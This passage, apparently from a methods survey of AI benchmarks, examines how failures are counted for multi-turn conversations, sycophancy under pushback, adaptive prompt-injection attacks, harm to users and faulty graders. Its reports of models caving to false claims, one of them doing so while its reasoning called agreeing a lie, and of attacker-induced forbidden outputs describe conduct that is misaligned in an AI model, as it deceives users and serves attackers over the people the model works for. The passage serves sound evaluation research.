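Half of the 320 failures disappeared when the models received the facts in a single prompt. The result is clear in the first two rows, where the single prompt fixed most of the failures and caused few new ones. The models could do these tasks but failed when the facts were spread over a conversation.

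For projects that grow too large, Chen and colleagues suggest that the mismatch is easier to see when all the additions arrive together. This probably explains some of the cases, but 45% of the conversations that models had handled correctly failed when presented as a single prompt. For unanswered questions, only one of 64 failures became a pass in the single-prompt version, and only three of 22 passes remained passes. Conversation can't be the main cause of these failures. It may even help, because it gives the system several chances to raise a doubt before the user asks for the next step.

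Chen and colleagues tested three simple remedies: reminding models to keep track of the user's situation, having them summarize it, and having them check their final answer. None raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6 percentage points. When a project had grown too large, the final check led models to revise 60% of their drafts but fixed none of the failures. The reminder could also make answers worse. One model treated a user's general liking for do-it-yourself work as a strict rule and recommended replacing an electrical panel without an electrician.

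### When the right answer is "stop"

Scores in the two hardest categories also depend on what the benchmark accepts as a good reply. In one scenario, a recent graduate asks whether a social media business can win eight clients within three months. GPT-5.5 questioned the figures and the workload. The graduate later said they were going to visit their first potential client and asked whether there was anything else to think about. GPT-5.5 gave advice on the sales pitch and failed, because the benchmark required the reply to tell the graduate to resolve the earlier problems first. Kimi K2.5 gave that advice and passed.

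Some people would prefer GPT-5.5's reply, because the model had already raised its concerns and the graduate might have considered them and decided to go ahead. The grader looks only at the last reply, so an earlier warning earns no credit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are conversational policies they wrote themselves. The criterion is easier to defend for the small bakery described earlier, whose plans clearly exceeded what its staff could do, than for an adult who wants to take a business risk.

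A system that habitually told users to stop would do well in both categories. The scores suggest that models differ in how often they do this. Kimi K3 had the highest pass rates in these two categories but the lowest for setting aside a preference, where GPT-5.5 had the highest. The averages of about 25% therefore measure both how readily a system contradicts the user's latest request and whether it notices a problem.

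### Are later questions harder?

Scores often fall as a conversation goes on, but the later requests may be harder. Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, studied this with real questions from a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients. They gave five models the patients' questions from 238 discussions one at a time, keeping each model's earlier answers in the history. GPT-4o compared each answer with the physician's and gave it 100, 50 or 0 points.

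To find out whether the models' own mistakes were misleading them, Munnangi and Savage then replaced the models' earlier answers with the physicians'.

| Model | First question | Third question | Third question, after physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
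| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

With the physicians' answers, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama did worse than before, Claude Haiku improved slightly, and the difference for Gemini could be due to chance. If earlier mistakes had caused most of the decline, the physicians' answers should have reversed it. Munnangi and Savage conclude that harder questions are the main reason for the decline.

The test rules out the models' own errors as the main cause, but it does not isolate the difficulty of the questions. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386. A model that adapts to the shorter style may leave out a warning that the grader expects. This could explain why correct earlier answers lowered some scores.

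Some of the later messages are also not really questions. A patient may just thank the physician, who then mentions symptoms that would require urgent care. A model that replies politely without mentioning these symptoms can get zero points. A lower score on such a message depends on what one physician chose to add, and is little evidence of how well the model follows a long conversation.

Models were more likely to give a completely wrong answer after another completely wrong one (35% to 44% of the time, depending on the model) than after a correct one (6% to 22%). This does not show that one error caused the next, because a patient with an unusual condition may ask several difficult questions in a row.

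A similar decline can appear when the grader doesn't see the full history. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools, agents scored 2 to 16 points higher on opening requests than on the second follow-up. But the grader did not see what the tools had returned during earlier requests, so it may have penalized agents for correctly reusing that information.

A more direct test would be to put each later question into a single prompt, together with the background needed to understand it. If the score recovered, that would mean the conversation caused the drop; otherwise, the question itself would be hard.

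## How is failure counted when the user pushes back or tries to cause harm?

When the user is stubborn or hostile, researchers usually count a run as failed if the system gives in even once, so the failure rate rises with the number of turns or attempts they allow. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user kept insisting on a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Terra failed 25% of runs within five turns and 65% within 25.

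### When the user disputes a correct answer

In one of those runs, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly replied that the sensors detect metal. The user kept objecting, and in turn 12 the system agreed with the user. (In this section, a turn is one user message together with the system's reply.)

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, proposed two measures for such runs. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In their benchmark, SYCON-Bench, each run has five turns, the researchers prepared the user's messages in advance, and GPT-4o judges every reply. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the reply in turn $t$ keeps to the expected position and 0 if it does not. For one run,

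$$\text{turn of flip} = \min\{t : y_t = 0\}, \qquad \text{number of flips} = \sum_{t=2}^{5} \mathbf{1}[y_t \neq y_{t-1}],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's scores are averages over runs. Some of the published averages for the turn of flip are below 1, so they apparently count the replies before the first lapse. The table follows that convention.

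| Five replies | Turn of flip | Number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 5 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong four times | 1 | 1 |
| Right, wrong, then right three times | 1 | 2 |
| Right four times, then wrong | 4 | 1 |
| All wrong | 0 | 0 |

Neither measure is enough by itself. A system that is always wrong has zero flips, the same as a perfect one. A system that gives way and then recovers has more flips than one that gives way and stays wrong. Hong and colleagues report both measures for debates in which the system had to defend an assigned position while the user repeated the same objection four times. On average, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct held its position for 0.83 replies and flipped 2.63 times out of a possible four. For o3-mini, the figures were 4.97 and 0.01.

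In the last row of the table, the system had no correct answer to abandon, so Tang and colleagues report separately how often the first reply lacks the correct answer. Their simulated user writes each objection in response to the system's latest reply, for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that contain a false assumption and 100 that take a stereotype for granted.

| System | False assumption: first reply lacks the correct answer | Failed within 5 turns | Within 10 | Within 25 | Stereotype: failed within 25 turns |
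|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% | 62% |

After five turns, DeepSeek and Gemini look equally firm, but after ten they are 17 points apart. The average turn of failure also depends on the turn limit, because a run without a failure counts as lasting until the limit. GPT-5.6 Terra's average is 4.6 with a limit of five turns and 14.7 with a limit of 25.

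The failure rates include runs in which the first reply lacked the correct answer. This makes little difference for the four systems in the table, but a lot for weaker ones. Olmo3-7b-Instruct, a small open model, gave no correct answer in its first reply to 37% of the questions with a false assumption, and by the fifth turn it had failed 57% of all these questions. It gave way on 20 of the 63 questions it got right at first, or 32%.

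After the first turn, Tang and colleagues count a reply as a failure only if the system presents the false claim as generally true, in its own voice. A reply that drops the correct answer without comment passes, so the rates leave out milder ways of giving in. Grading errors can push the rates up, because a run ends at the first reply that the grader, Claude Sonnet 5, marks as a failure. If it wrongly marked 1% of replies as failures, about 22% of faultless runs would be marked as failures within 25 turns. GPT-5.6 Terra had no failures in the first five turns of its 100 stereotype runs, so the real error rate is probably lower, at least early in a run.

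A system can also give in to the user while it still has the right answer. In the traffic light run, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a corrective note, but its reply left the note out. Tang and colleagues found the correct position still present in the reasoning in between 50% and 89% of the failures they analysed.

### When changing the answer is right

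Sometimes the user is right to object, so a benchmark should report separately how often a system abandons correct answers and how often it corrects wrong ones. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the user disputes every answer. The system then abandons 16 of its 80 correct answers, or a fifth, and corrects 15 of its 20 wrong ones, or three quarters. Neither the total of 31 changed answers nor the fall in accuracy from 80% to 79% shows these two rates. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) splits its results in this way. For every model and type of objection, the models were less likely to accept the user's counterargument if their first answer had been correct.

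A University of Arizona study published in *Scientific Reports* tested whether models resist false claims and correct their mistakes. According to University of Arizona News' *Study*, the researchers repeated false statements to seven models over long conversations, argued with them with growing insistence, and gave them a second chance to correct their errors. The models are old by now and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5 was the most prone to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics.

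Four of the models corrected every error when they got a second chance. This is reassuring only if the same models keep their correct answers when challenged, because a system that reverses itself whenever someone asks it to look again would also correct every error on true-or-false statements. The study also found that some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the researchers call "reverberation". Hong and colleagues' number-of-flips metric would detect this. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model, but mostly because the researchers could not reliably interpret its sarcastic replies, so its rank may reflect the grading as much as the model's behavior.

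*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) has separate rules for resisting pressure and for accepting evidence. In its example, a team leader wants to complain about a colleague who missed a deadline and suspects it was deliberate. If the leader merely insists, the system should keep saying that nobody has shown intent. If the leader produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the system should change its view. *FIGS* criticizes SYCON-Bench for not making this distinction.

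The benchmark tested eight models in five-turn conversations. The share of runs that failed for sycophancy ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Sycophancy here covers seven rules, including one against excessive praise, so it is broader than giving in to pressure. On average, models broke the rule about resisting pressure in 33% of runs. They never broke the rule about accepting evidence, so the benchmark has not yet shown that it can detect this failure.

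A grader can also mistake sympathy for giving in to the user. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore grade separately whether the system acknowledges the feelings and circumstances the user has shared. When they instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to prioritize accuracy, its sycophancy failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its acknowledgment failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

### Attack success rate

When the other side is an attacker, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, allow each attack up to 15 rounds and stop at the first success. With a limit of $k$ rounds,

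$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{\text{attacks that succeed at least once in the first } k \text{ rounds}}{\text{all attacks}}.$$

In each of the 21 scenarios, a language model does an office task, such as assessing suppliers, while an attacking model controls part of the text it reads. Program code checks whether the attack succeeded, for example whether a particular supplier received a security score of at least 70 or a forbidden referral code appeared in a draft reply to a customer. The systems only produce text, so a successful attack results in a forbidden output but no real transfer or purchase.

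Three models played both attacker and defender, with five attacks per scenario for each pairing, or 945 in total. Jain and colleagues then scored the same records at different cutoffs:

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would make all three systems look almost perfectly secure. The rates were still rising at round 15, so more rounds could raise them further. An abstract by Jain and colleagues for ICML, a machine learning conference, gives a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.

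The number of successful attacks also depends on how success is defined. Under the main rule, 108 of the 945 attacks succeeded. Under a broader rule that searched the whole output for forbidden text, 152 did. The broader rule raised the count for Claude Opus 4.6 from 25 to 48 and for GPT-5.4 from 30 to 34, so Opus looks slightly more secure than GPT-5.4 under the main rule but less secure under the broader one. In some of the extra successes, the system repeated forbidden text that the attacker had supplied, which was a violation but revealed nothing new. The main rule also missed some real disclosures because it ignored certain outputs that looked like refusals.

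The referral code scenario accounts for 30 of the 108 successes. Under its rule, the code counts as a success even when it appears in a reply to the attacker's own message, where no other customer would see it. Without that scenario, Opus and GPT-5.4 would have 17 successes each.

The rate also depends on which model attacks. Opus succeeded in 53 of its 315 attacks, Gemini in 38 and GPT-5.4 in 17. A successful attack does not always work again. When Jain and colleagues repeated 62 successful sequences of messages three times each against the same system, 67% of the trials succeeded, while 12% of trials succeeded against the other two systems.

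### Fifteen attempts or one conversation

*Adaptive Adversaries* starts a new session with the system under attack in every round, and only the attacker remembers the earlier rounds. Fifteen rounds are therefore fifteen separate one-turn conversations, although the paper calls its benchmark multi-turn.

In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (Cai, 2026), an attacker has eight attempts to make DeepSeek-Chat give a particular false answer to a factual question, and the system has no memory of earlier attempts. Depending on the method, attackers succeeded on 90% to 96% of 50 questions. An attempt counts as a success if the false answer appears in the system's output, even if the system did not accept it. A model reviewed the successful replies and judged that in 15% to 21% of them, the system was only following instructions or answering within a hypothetical.

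In the notation introduced earlier for adaptive conversations, the system $a$ answers the attacker's message $u_k$ either without or with the history $H_{k-1}$:

$$v_k \sim a(\cdot \mid u_k) \ \text{ in separate attempts}, \qquad v_k \sim a(\cdot \mid H_{k-1}, u_k) \ \text{ in one conversation}.$$

When each attempt is a new conversation, earlier attempts can't make the system more cautious or more likely to give in. The result is the probability that the system fails in at least one of several attempts. Tang and colleagues instead measure whether a system abandons a position after defending it several times in the same conversation.

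Cai argues that memory protects a system because a model that has refused once tends to stay consistent, but the experiment did not include a system with memory. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of memory on three of their scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 cases (57.4%) when the system forgot each round and in 17 of 54 (31.5%) when it remembered. When the system remembered and the attacker also had instructions meant for a continuing conversation, attacks succeeded in 8 of 54 cases (14.8%). Those instructions were supposed to suit the attacker better but did not help, so a skilled attacker could probably succeed more than 14.8% of the time against a system with memory.

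Measuring failure over separate attempts suits a system that reads incoming email, because anyone can send another message and the system may treat each one as new. The failure rate within one conversation matters more for a chatbot whose user keeps arguing. A company can reduce the risk from separate attempts by limiting how often one person can try, and the risk within a conversation by limiting its length.

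### Harm to the user

A system can also harm a user who has no bad intentions, for instance by encouraging dependence or by doing a student's work. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* tests for this with a simulated user who has set aims for certain turns and words each message to fit the system's last reply. In one scenario, a learner can't choose between a design course and a programming course and asks the system to decide. In turn three, the learner might mention that the enrollment deadline is approaching. The benchmark checks whether the system still invites the learner to think about their own interests.

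The fixed aims make the conversations more comparable. Pairs of repeated conversations differed on 6.1% of the planned aims, compared with 18.9% when the simulated user had no aims for particular turns.

The benchmark covers 809 behaviors, of which 460 are desirable and 349 harmful. Each behavior has six scenarios, three with a teenager and three with an adult, and each of ten models had one conversation of up to six turns in every scenario. GPT-5.6 Luna grades the whole conversation on whether the behavior occurred. Models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. The rate of avoiding harmful behavior ranged from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

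The two groups contain different behaviors, so the gap between 68.7% and 53.1% does not show that avoiding harm is harder than being helpful. The way behaviors are counted may also contribute to the gap. If one instance of a behavior is enough for the grader, extra turns tend to raise the first figure and lower the second.

Grading the whole conversation catches failures that grading only the last reply would miss. In one conversation, a simulated user was considering a job in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a way to compare the options. When the user demanded a definite answer, it told them to turn the job down, and it later admitted that it had been too certain.

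The benchmark counts behaviors ranging from unsafe medical advice to pet names as harmful, and it does not measure whether anyone is worse off afterwards. People also disagree about some of these behaviors. On the four that several outside experts reviewed, pairs of experts gave the same verdict 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the behavior. The automatic grader agreed with the majority of experts in 83% of cases. No model passed any conversation on a group of seven behaviors that concern intruding on a user's planning, but the researchers want to check the grading before they attribute this to the models.

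### Why a stress test does not measure ordinary use

The ImpactBench researchers warn that their scenarios are stress tests and that the failure rates do not estimate how often these behaviors occur in ordinary use. The overall rate in ordinary use is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_s P(s)\, P(\text{failure} \mid s),$$

where $s$ is a type of situation. A stress test estimates the second factor for situations that its designers chose, and says nothing about how common they are. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 has a user who insists on a false claim for five turns, and that the system gives way in 25% of these. Such failures would then occur in one conversation in 4,000, not one in four.

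Designers also deliberately look for difficult situations. Pulipaka and colleagues created two versions of every scenario, and when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, they kept that one. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios, aiming for attacks between equally strong models to succeed 30% to 70% of the time. In ImpactBench, expert reviewers judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the system in 71% of the conversations they read.

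The failure rate in everyday use could still be higher than the rate in a stress test, and measuring it requires real conversations. An attacking model may refuse to try things that a human attacker would, and a six-turn conversation cannot show dependence that develops over months. The product may also be configured differently from the tested model. The instruction to prioritize accuracy cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failure rate by 57 percentage points, and a company's own instructions could raise or lower the rate.

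How often a situation comes up in ordinary use matters less for security, because an attacker can choose the situation in which a system is weakest. In a larger follow-up by Jain and colleagues, 47 of 60 attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro when its task was to decide whether a conference should accept a paper, while none succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. When the task was to help with code while keeping a previous user's password secret, 38 of 60 attacks succeeded against Opus and 12 against Gemini. A company that wants to use one of these models for either task would learn more from these results than from an average over 21 scenarios.

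## How many recorded failures are errors of the benchmark?

The share of recorded failures that are errors of the benchmark varies a lot between benchmarks. In *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Amazon corrected τ-bench's airline tasks, and GPT-5's failure rate on them fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. In Tool-Veritas, a newer benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues, experts still disagreed with 19 of 74 recorded failures.

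### Where false verdicts come from

A false failure is a successful run that the benchmark marks as failed, and a false pass is a failed run that it marks as successful. For example, a customer may want to fly to Seattle on 22 May instead of 20 May. If the answer key wrongly lists a flight on 21 May, every agent that books the correct date fails. Even if the key is right, a model that grades the conversation may miss the customer's agreement to the change. The simulated customer may also choose a 9 o'clock flight even though she can't leave before 11, and the agent then fails for booking what she asked for. She could also make the task too easy by proposing the cancellation and new booking herself.

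Repeated runs help tell these errors apart. A wrong answer key usually produces the same false verdict every time, while the errors of a model grader or a simulated user tend to vary between runs. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake. If 10% of the tasks have a wrong key, the agent scores 90% both on single runs and on pass^8 (eight successes in eight runs). If every run instead has an independent 10% chance of a false failure, the agent still scores 90% on single runs but only 43% on pass^8. Some of the unreliability attributed to agents may therefore come from the grader or the simulated user.

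### What experts found when they checked the verdicts

For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, three experts read the complete records of 496 graded runs from four families of benchmarks for tool-using agents. This took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run. They disagreed with 92 of the benchmarks' verdicts.

| Benchmark | Grader | Runs checked | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database check and statements about the conversation | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
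| MCP-Atlas | Language model | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Code | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| All | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

Grading by code did not guarantee fewer errors. BFCL v4 compares the agent's tool calls and the final state with an answer key, and it sometimes failed a run over punctuation or a field unrelated to the request. Vaghasiya and colleagues tested only one agent per benchmark, so another agent might run into different errors.

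Of the 11 rejected verdicts in τ²-bench retail, eight were false failures and three were false passes. Correcting all 11 would lower the failure rate by only 4.5 percentage points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The eight false failures would still mislead a developer who reads the failed runs to find out what to fix.

In one of the false failures, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, so the agent told her $708. It had also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. But the answer key required the text "1628", a total that included the flights she was cancelling, and the run failed. The code that searched for the text worked exactly as intended, and a flawless grader with the same key would have reached the same verdict. An agent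 that forgot to leave out the cancelled flights would have passed. (The paper presents this as a retail case although it concerns flights, so its retail figure may include some airline tasks.)

A benchmark can grade most runs correctly and still be wrong about many of the failures it records. The experts agreed with Tool-Veritas on 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5%. But the benchmark recorded only 74 failures, and all 19 disagreements were among them, so about a quarter of its recorded failures were false. This matters more as systems improve, because there are fewer genuine failures and more successful runs that a grader can wrongly reject.

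False failures also affected some systems more than others. Tool-Veritas recorded 12 failures in 70 runs by GPT-4o-mini, and the experts rejected six of them. It recorded four by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the experts confirmed all four. Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o-mini was therefore eight successes by the benchmark's count and two by the experts' count.

### Wrong answer keys and broken tasks

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returns only empty replies passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. These are the tasks in which the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent built on GPT-4o passed fewer of the airline tasks, 35%. Any agent that copies out the whole database passes another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, because the grader only checks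 whether certain text appears somewhere in the output.

This does not mean that 38% of passes are false, because a real agent can pass the same tasks by looking up the rules and refusing. But it does change what a failure rate means, since an agent that says nothing would fail 62% of the original airline tasks. By contrast, agents without the bank's documents passed only about 2% of τ-Knowledge's banking tasks. Shi and colleagues attribute those passes to two tasks that check whether the agent invents information that doesn't exist.

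Zhu and colleagues examined ten agent benchmarks and found flaws in the grading of seven. A partly different set of seven had flaws in their tasks, so an agent could pass without the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, or fail despite having it.

Cuadron and colleagues manually checked every airline and retail task in τ-bench. One retail answer key required the agent to exchange an item for an identical one, although the shop's policy requires a different option. One airline answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and the customer wanted to do neither. Another airline answer key listed the wrong passengers on the new bookings. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks.

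They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions left out necessary details. For example, a customer asked to pay with "the credit card" but had two cards on file, and the benchmark accepted only one. The corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, has new answer keys, fuller instructions and, for some tasks, several acceptable solutions. The table gives average failure rates over three runs.

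| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 21.1% | 22.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.7% | 27.9% | 26.7% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 50.7% | 41.5% | 35.7% | 33.1% |

On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 came last of the three models, although the gaps were too small to separate them with only 50 tasks. On the corrected tasks, it came first, 20 points ahead of Qwen3, so the faulty tasks had hidden a large difference. Wrong answer keys probably lower a stronger model's score more, because a weaker model would have failed many of those tasks anyway.

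The corrections removed about 61% of GPT-5's airline failures, but not all of these had been wrongly graded. Fuller instructions can also make a task easier, because the simulated customer can give better answers to the agent's questions. Separating the two effects would require regrading the original conversations with the corrected answer keys.

A benchmark can also drop faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the 26-task set mentioned earlier, leaves out tasks whose answer key contains wrong passenger details, contains values of the wrong type, or breaks the airline's policy. It also leaves out tasks with ambiguous instructions and requests that are impossible because the dates have passed. Dropping tasks is quicker than repairing them, but each remaining task is worth almost four percentage points of the score, and the tasks most likely to contain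 errors may also have been the most complicated.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, later adopted many of Amazon's corrections in τ³-Bench, along with corrections from users such as Anthropic. Airline scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the tasks. For instance, GPT-5.1's 80% success rate on OpenRouter's leaderboard is above the ceiling that Cuadron and colleagues estimated, perhaps because the leaderboard uses tasks with some of the errors fixed.

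A few broken tasks may remain even after the corrections. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, ran three agents three times each on the updated tasks. In English, the agents passed 92% of airline tasks, 95.6% of retail tasks and all telecom tasks at least once in the nine runs. All nine runs failed the other four airline and five retail tasks, which may be impossible or merely hard, so their answer keys are worth rereading.

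### Graders that give different verdicts

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks. The success rate averaged 69.4% and ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. If the agent had had a 69.4% chance of passing each task in each run, the standard deviation would have been about 4.7 points. The success rate therefore varied at least as much as it would have if no task had been reliably easy or hard.

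The benchmark's grading method is part of the explanation. For each task, a language model writes a list of key points that a good solution should contain, and then a model judges the run against that list. The grader repeats both stages in every evaluation, so an agent that does the same thing twice can face stricter criteria the second time. People had written out the steps for each task, but the grader uses them only if the model fails to produce a list.

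The 23 runs don't isolate how much the grader contributed to the variation in scores, because the agent also redid the tasks in each run. To measure that, researchers would have to grade the same saved conversations repeatedly, both with a fixed list of key points and with a new list each time. Until someone does this, the 18.9-point range is best read as a reason not to rely on a single run of this benchmark. It is too large to be an estimate of grading error alone.

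### When the simulated user makes the mistake

To check how well GPT-4.1 played the customer in τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues had two annotators read each conversation and the instructions given to the customer. The annotators looked for customer messages that broke the rules, contradicted the instructions, misused a tool or didn't fit the conversation. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible, as when the customer asked for something that contradicted its goal.

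The last column below compares the critical errors with GPT-4.1's failure rate as the agent. The figures are rough upper limits because they rest on the assumption that every critical error led to a recorded failure and that the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

| Tasks | Conversations checked | Any customer error | Critical error | Agent's failure rate | Failures that critical errors could explain |
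|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% | 26% | up to 46% |
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% | 44% | up to 30% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% | 66% | up to 9% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the mock phone, which leaves the customer less to make up. The difference in total errors supports this, but critical errors occurred in only six retail conversations and three telecom ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

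In τ-Knowledge, GPT-5.2 played the customer, and two annotators with experience in customer service found that it made critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations (2%). Agents failed most of these tasks, so the customer's errors can explain only about 3% of their failures. Nguyen and colleagues report a rate of 21% for English conversations, but they used a different model as the customer and had another model label the errors, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from each difference.

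All of these critical error rates cover only false failures and leave out errors that help the agent. If a customer volunteers a fact too early, the task is still possible, so the annotators would class the error as benign even if it turned a failure into a pass.

A simulated user's error rate also depends on the system it is talking to. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 travel bookings in which the user has to try options in a fixed order. In one booking, the user was supposed to ask for Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, but skipped to Friday after Monday failed. When the assistant only reported whether a booking had worked, the model playing the user followed its instructions in 62.8% of the bookings. When the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, the same model followed them in 92.8%. The assistant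 made almost no mistakes, so the difference came from the simulated user.

These bookings are unusually demanding, with instructions of about 929 words and 11 to 38 steps. Most customer-service tasks leave less room for such errors. But if a benchmark marks a run as failed whenever the user loses track, a system that writes short replies could get a higher failure rate than an equally capable one that repeats everything.

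### Correcting the rate for a faulty grader

If researchers know how often a grader is wrong, they can correct the failure rate without regrading every run. Let $p$ be the true failure rate. Let $s$ be the probability that the grader marks a genuine failure as a failure, and $f$ the probability that it marks a success as a failure. Recorded failures are the genuine ones the grader catches plus the successes it wrongly rejects, so the observed rate is

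$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f = f + p\,(s-f).$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for success rates. Researchers estimate $s$ and $f$ by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels on a sample of runs.

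Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes. If the measured failure rate is 30%, the true rate is $(0.30-0.10)/(0.90-0.10)$, or 25%, and about a quarter of the recorded failures were successes. If the measured rate is 12%, the true rate is $0.02/0.80$, or 2.5%, and about four fifths of the recorded failures were successes.

The second result is also much less certain. Suppose the researchers estimated $f$ from 100 successful runs, of which the grader rejected 10. The true value of $f$ could plausibly be between about 5% and 17%. If $f$ were 5%, the corrected rate would be 8% instead of 2.5%, and if $f$ were 17%, it would be negative. At an observed rate of 30%, changing $f$ from 10% to 5% only raises the corrected rate from 25% to 29%.

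A negative result means that the grader reported fewer failures than its false alarms alone should have produced. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews that uses the same correction, sets such results to zero. For a failure rate, it is more honest to report that the rate is too low for this grader to measure, and to give the upper end of the interval. A sensible way to calculate the interval, also used in that study, is to resample the data and the grader's error rates together, so that the interval reflects the uncertainty in both.

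The formula also becomes unreliable when $s$ and $f$ are close together, because it divides by a number near zero. A grader that marks 50% of failures and 40% of successes as failures barely distinguishes the two, and an error of two percentage points in its observed failure rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate.

Researchers sometimes use one pair of error rates to correct the results of several systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this is valid only if the grader has the same error rates on all of them. In the Tool-Veritas results for six models, the benchmark caught every failure that the experts found and rejected 5.2% of the successes. Correcting Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate with these averages would reduce it from 5.7% to 0.5%, although the experts had confirmed all of its failures. GPT-4o-mini's rate would fall from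 17.1% to 12.6%, but the experts put it at 8.6%. The correction is wrong for both models even though it gives the right average for all six. The numbers of runs are small, but the effect that Teja and colleagues found is another reason to expect a grader's error rates to differ between systems.

The safer method is to label some runs of every system and correct each system separately. In its simplest form, researchers take the grader's failure rate over all runs and subtract how much higher its rate was than the human reviewers' on the labelled runs. If the grader's overall rate is 30%, and in 100 labelled runs it found 29 failures where people found 24, the corrected rate is 25%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines a refined version called PPI++, which adjusts how much weight the grader's verdicts get. The method's main disadvantage is that it needs new human labels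 for each system.

These corrections can't identify which runs the grader got wrong, and they can be no more accurate than the human labels they rely on. If the reviewers had checked the agent's $708 against an answer key that listed $1,628, they would have agreed with the grader, and its error rate would have appeared to be zero.

### Comparing the remedies

Developers can easily find some errors before they publish any scores. Running an agent that does nothing would have shown that it passes 38% of the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues list many such checks for benchmark developers, including writing a program that solves each task and investigating when agents fail easy tasks but pass hard ones. For τ-Knowledge, two reviewers who had not written the tasks worked through at least one valid solution to each, and the researchers later read the agents' runs to look for unintended shortcuts.

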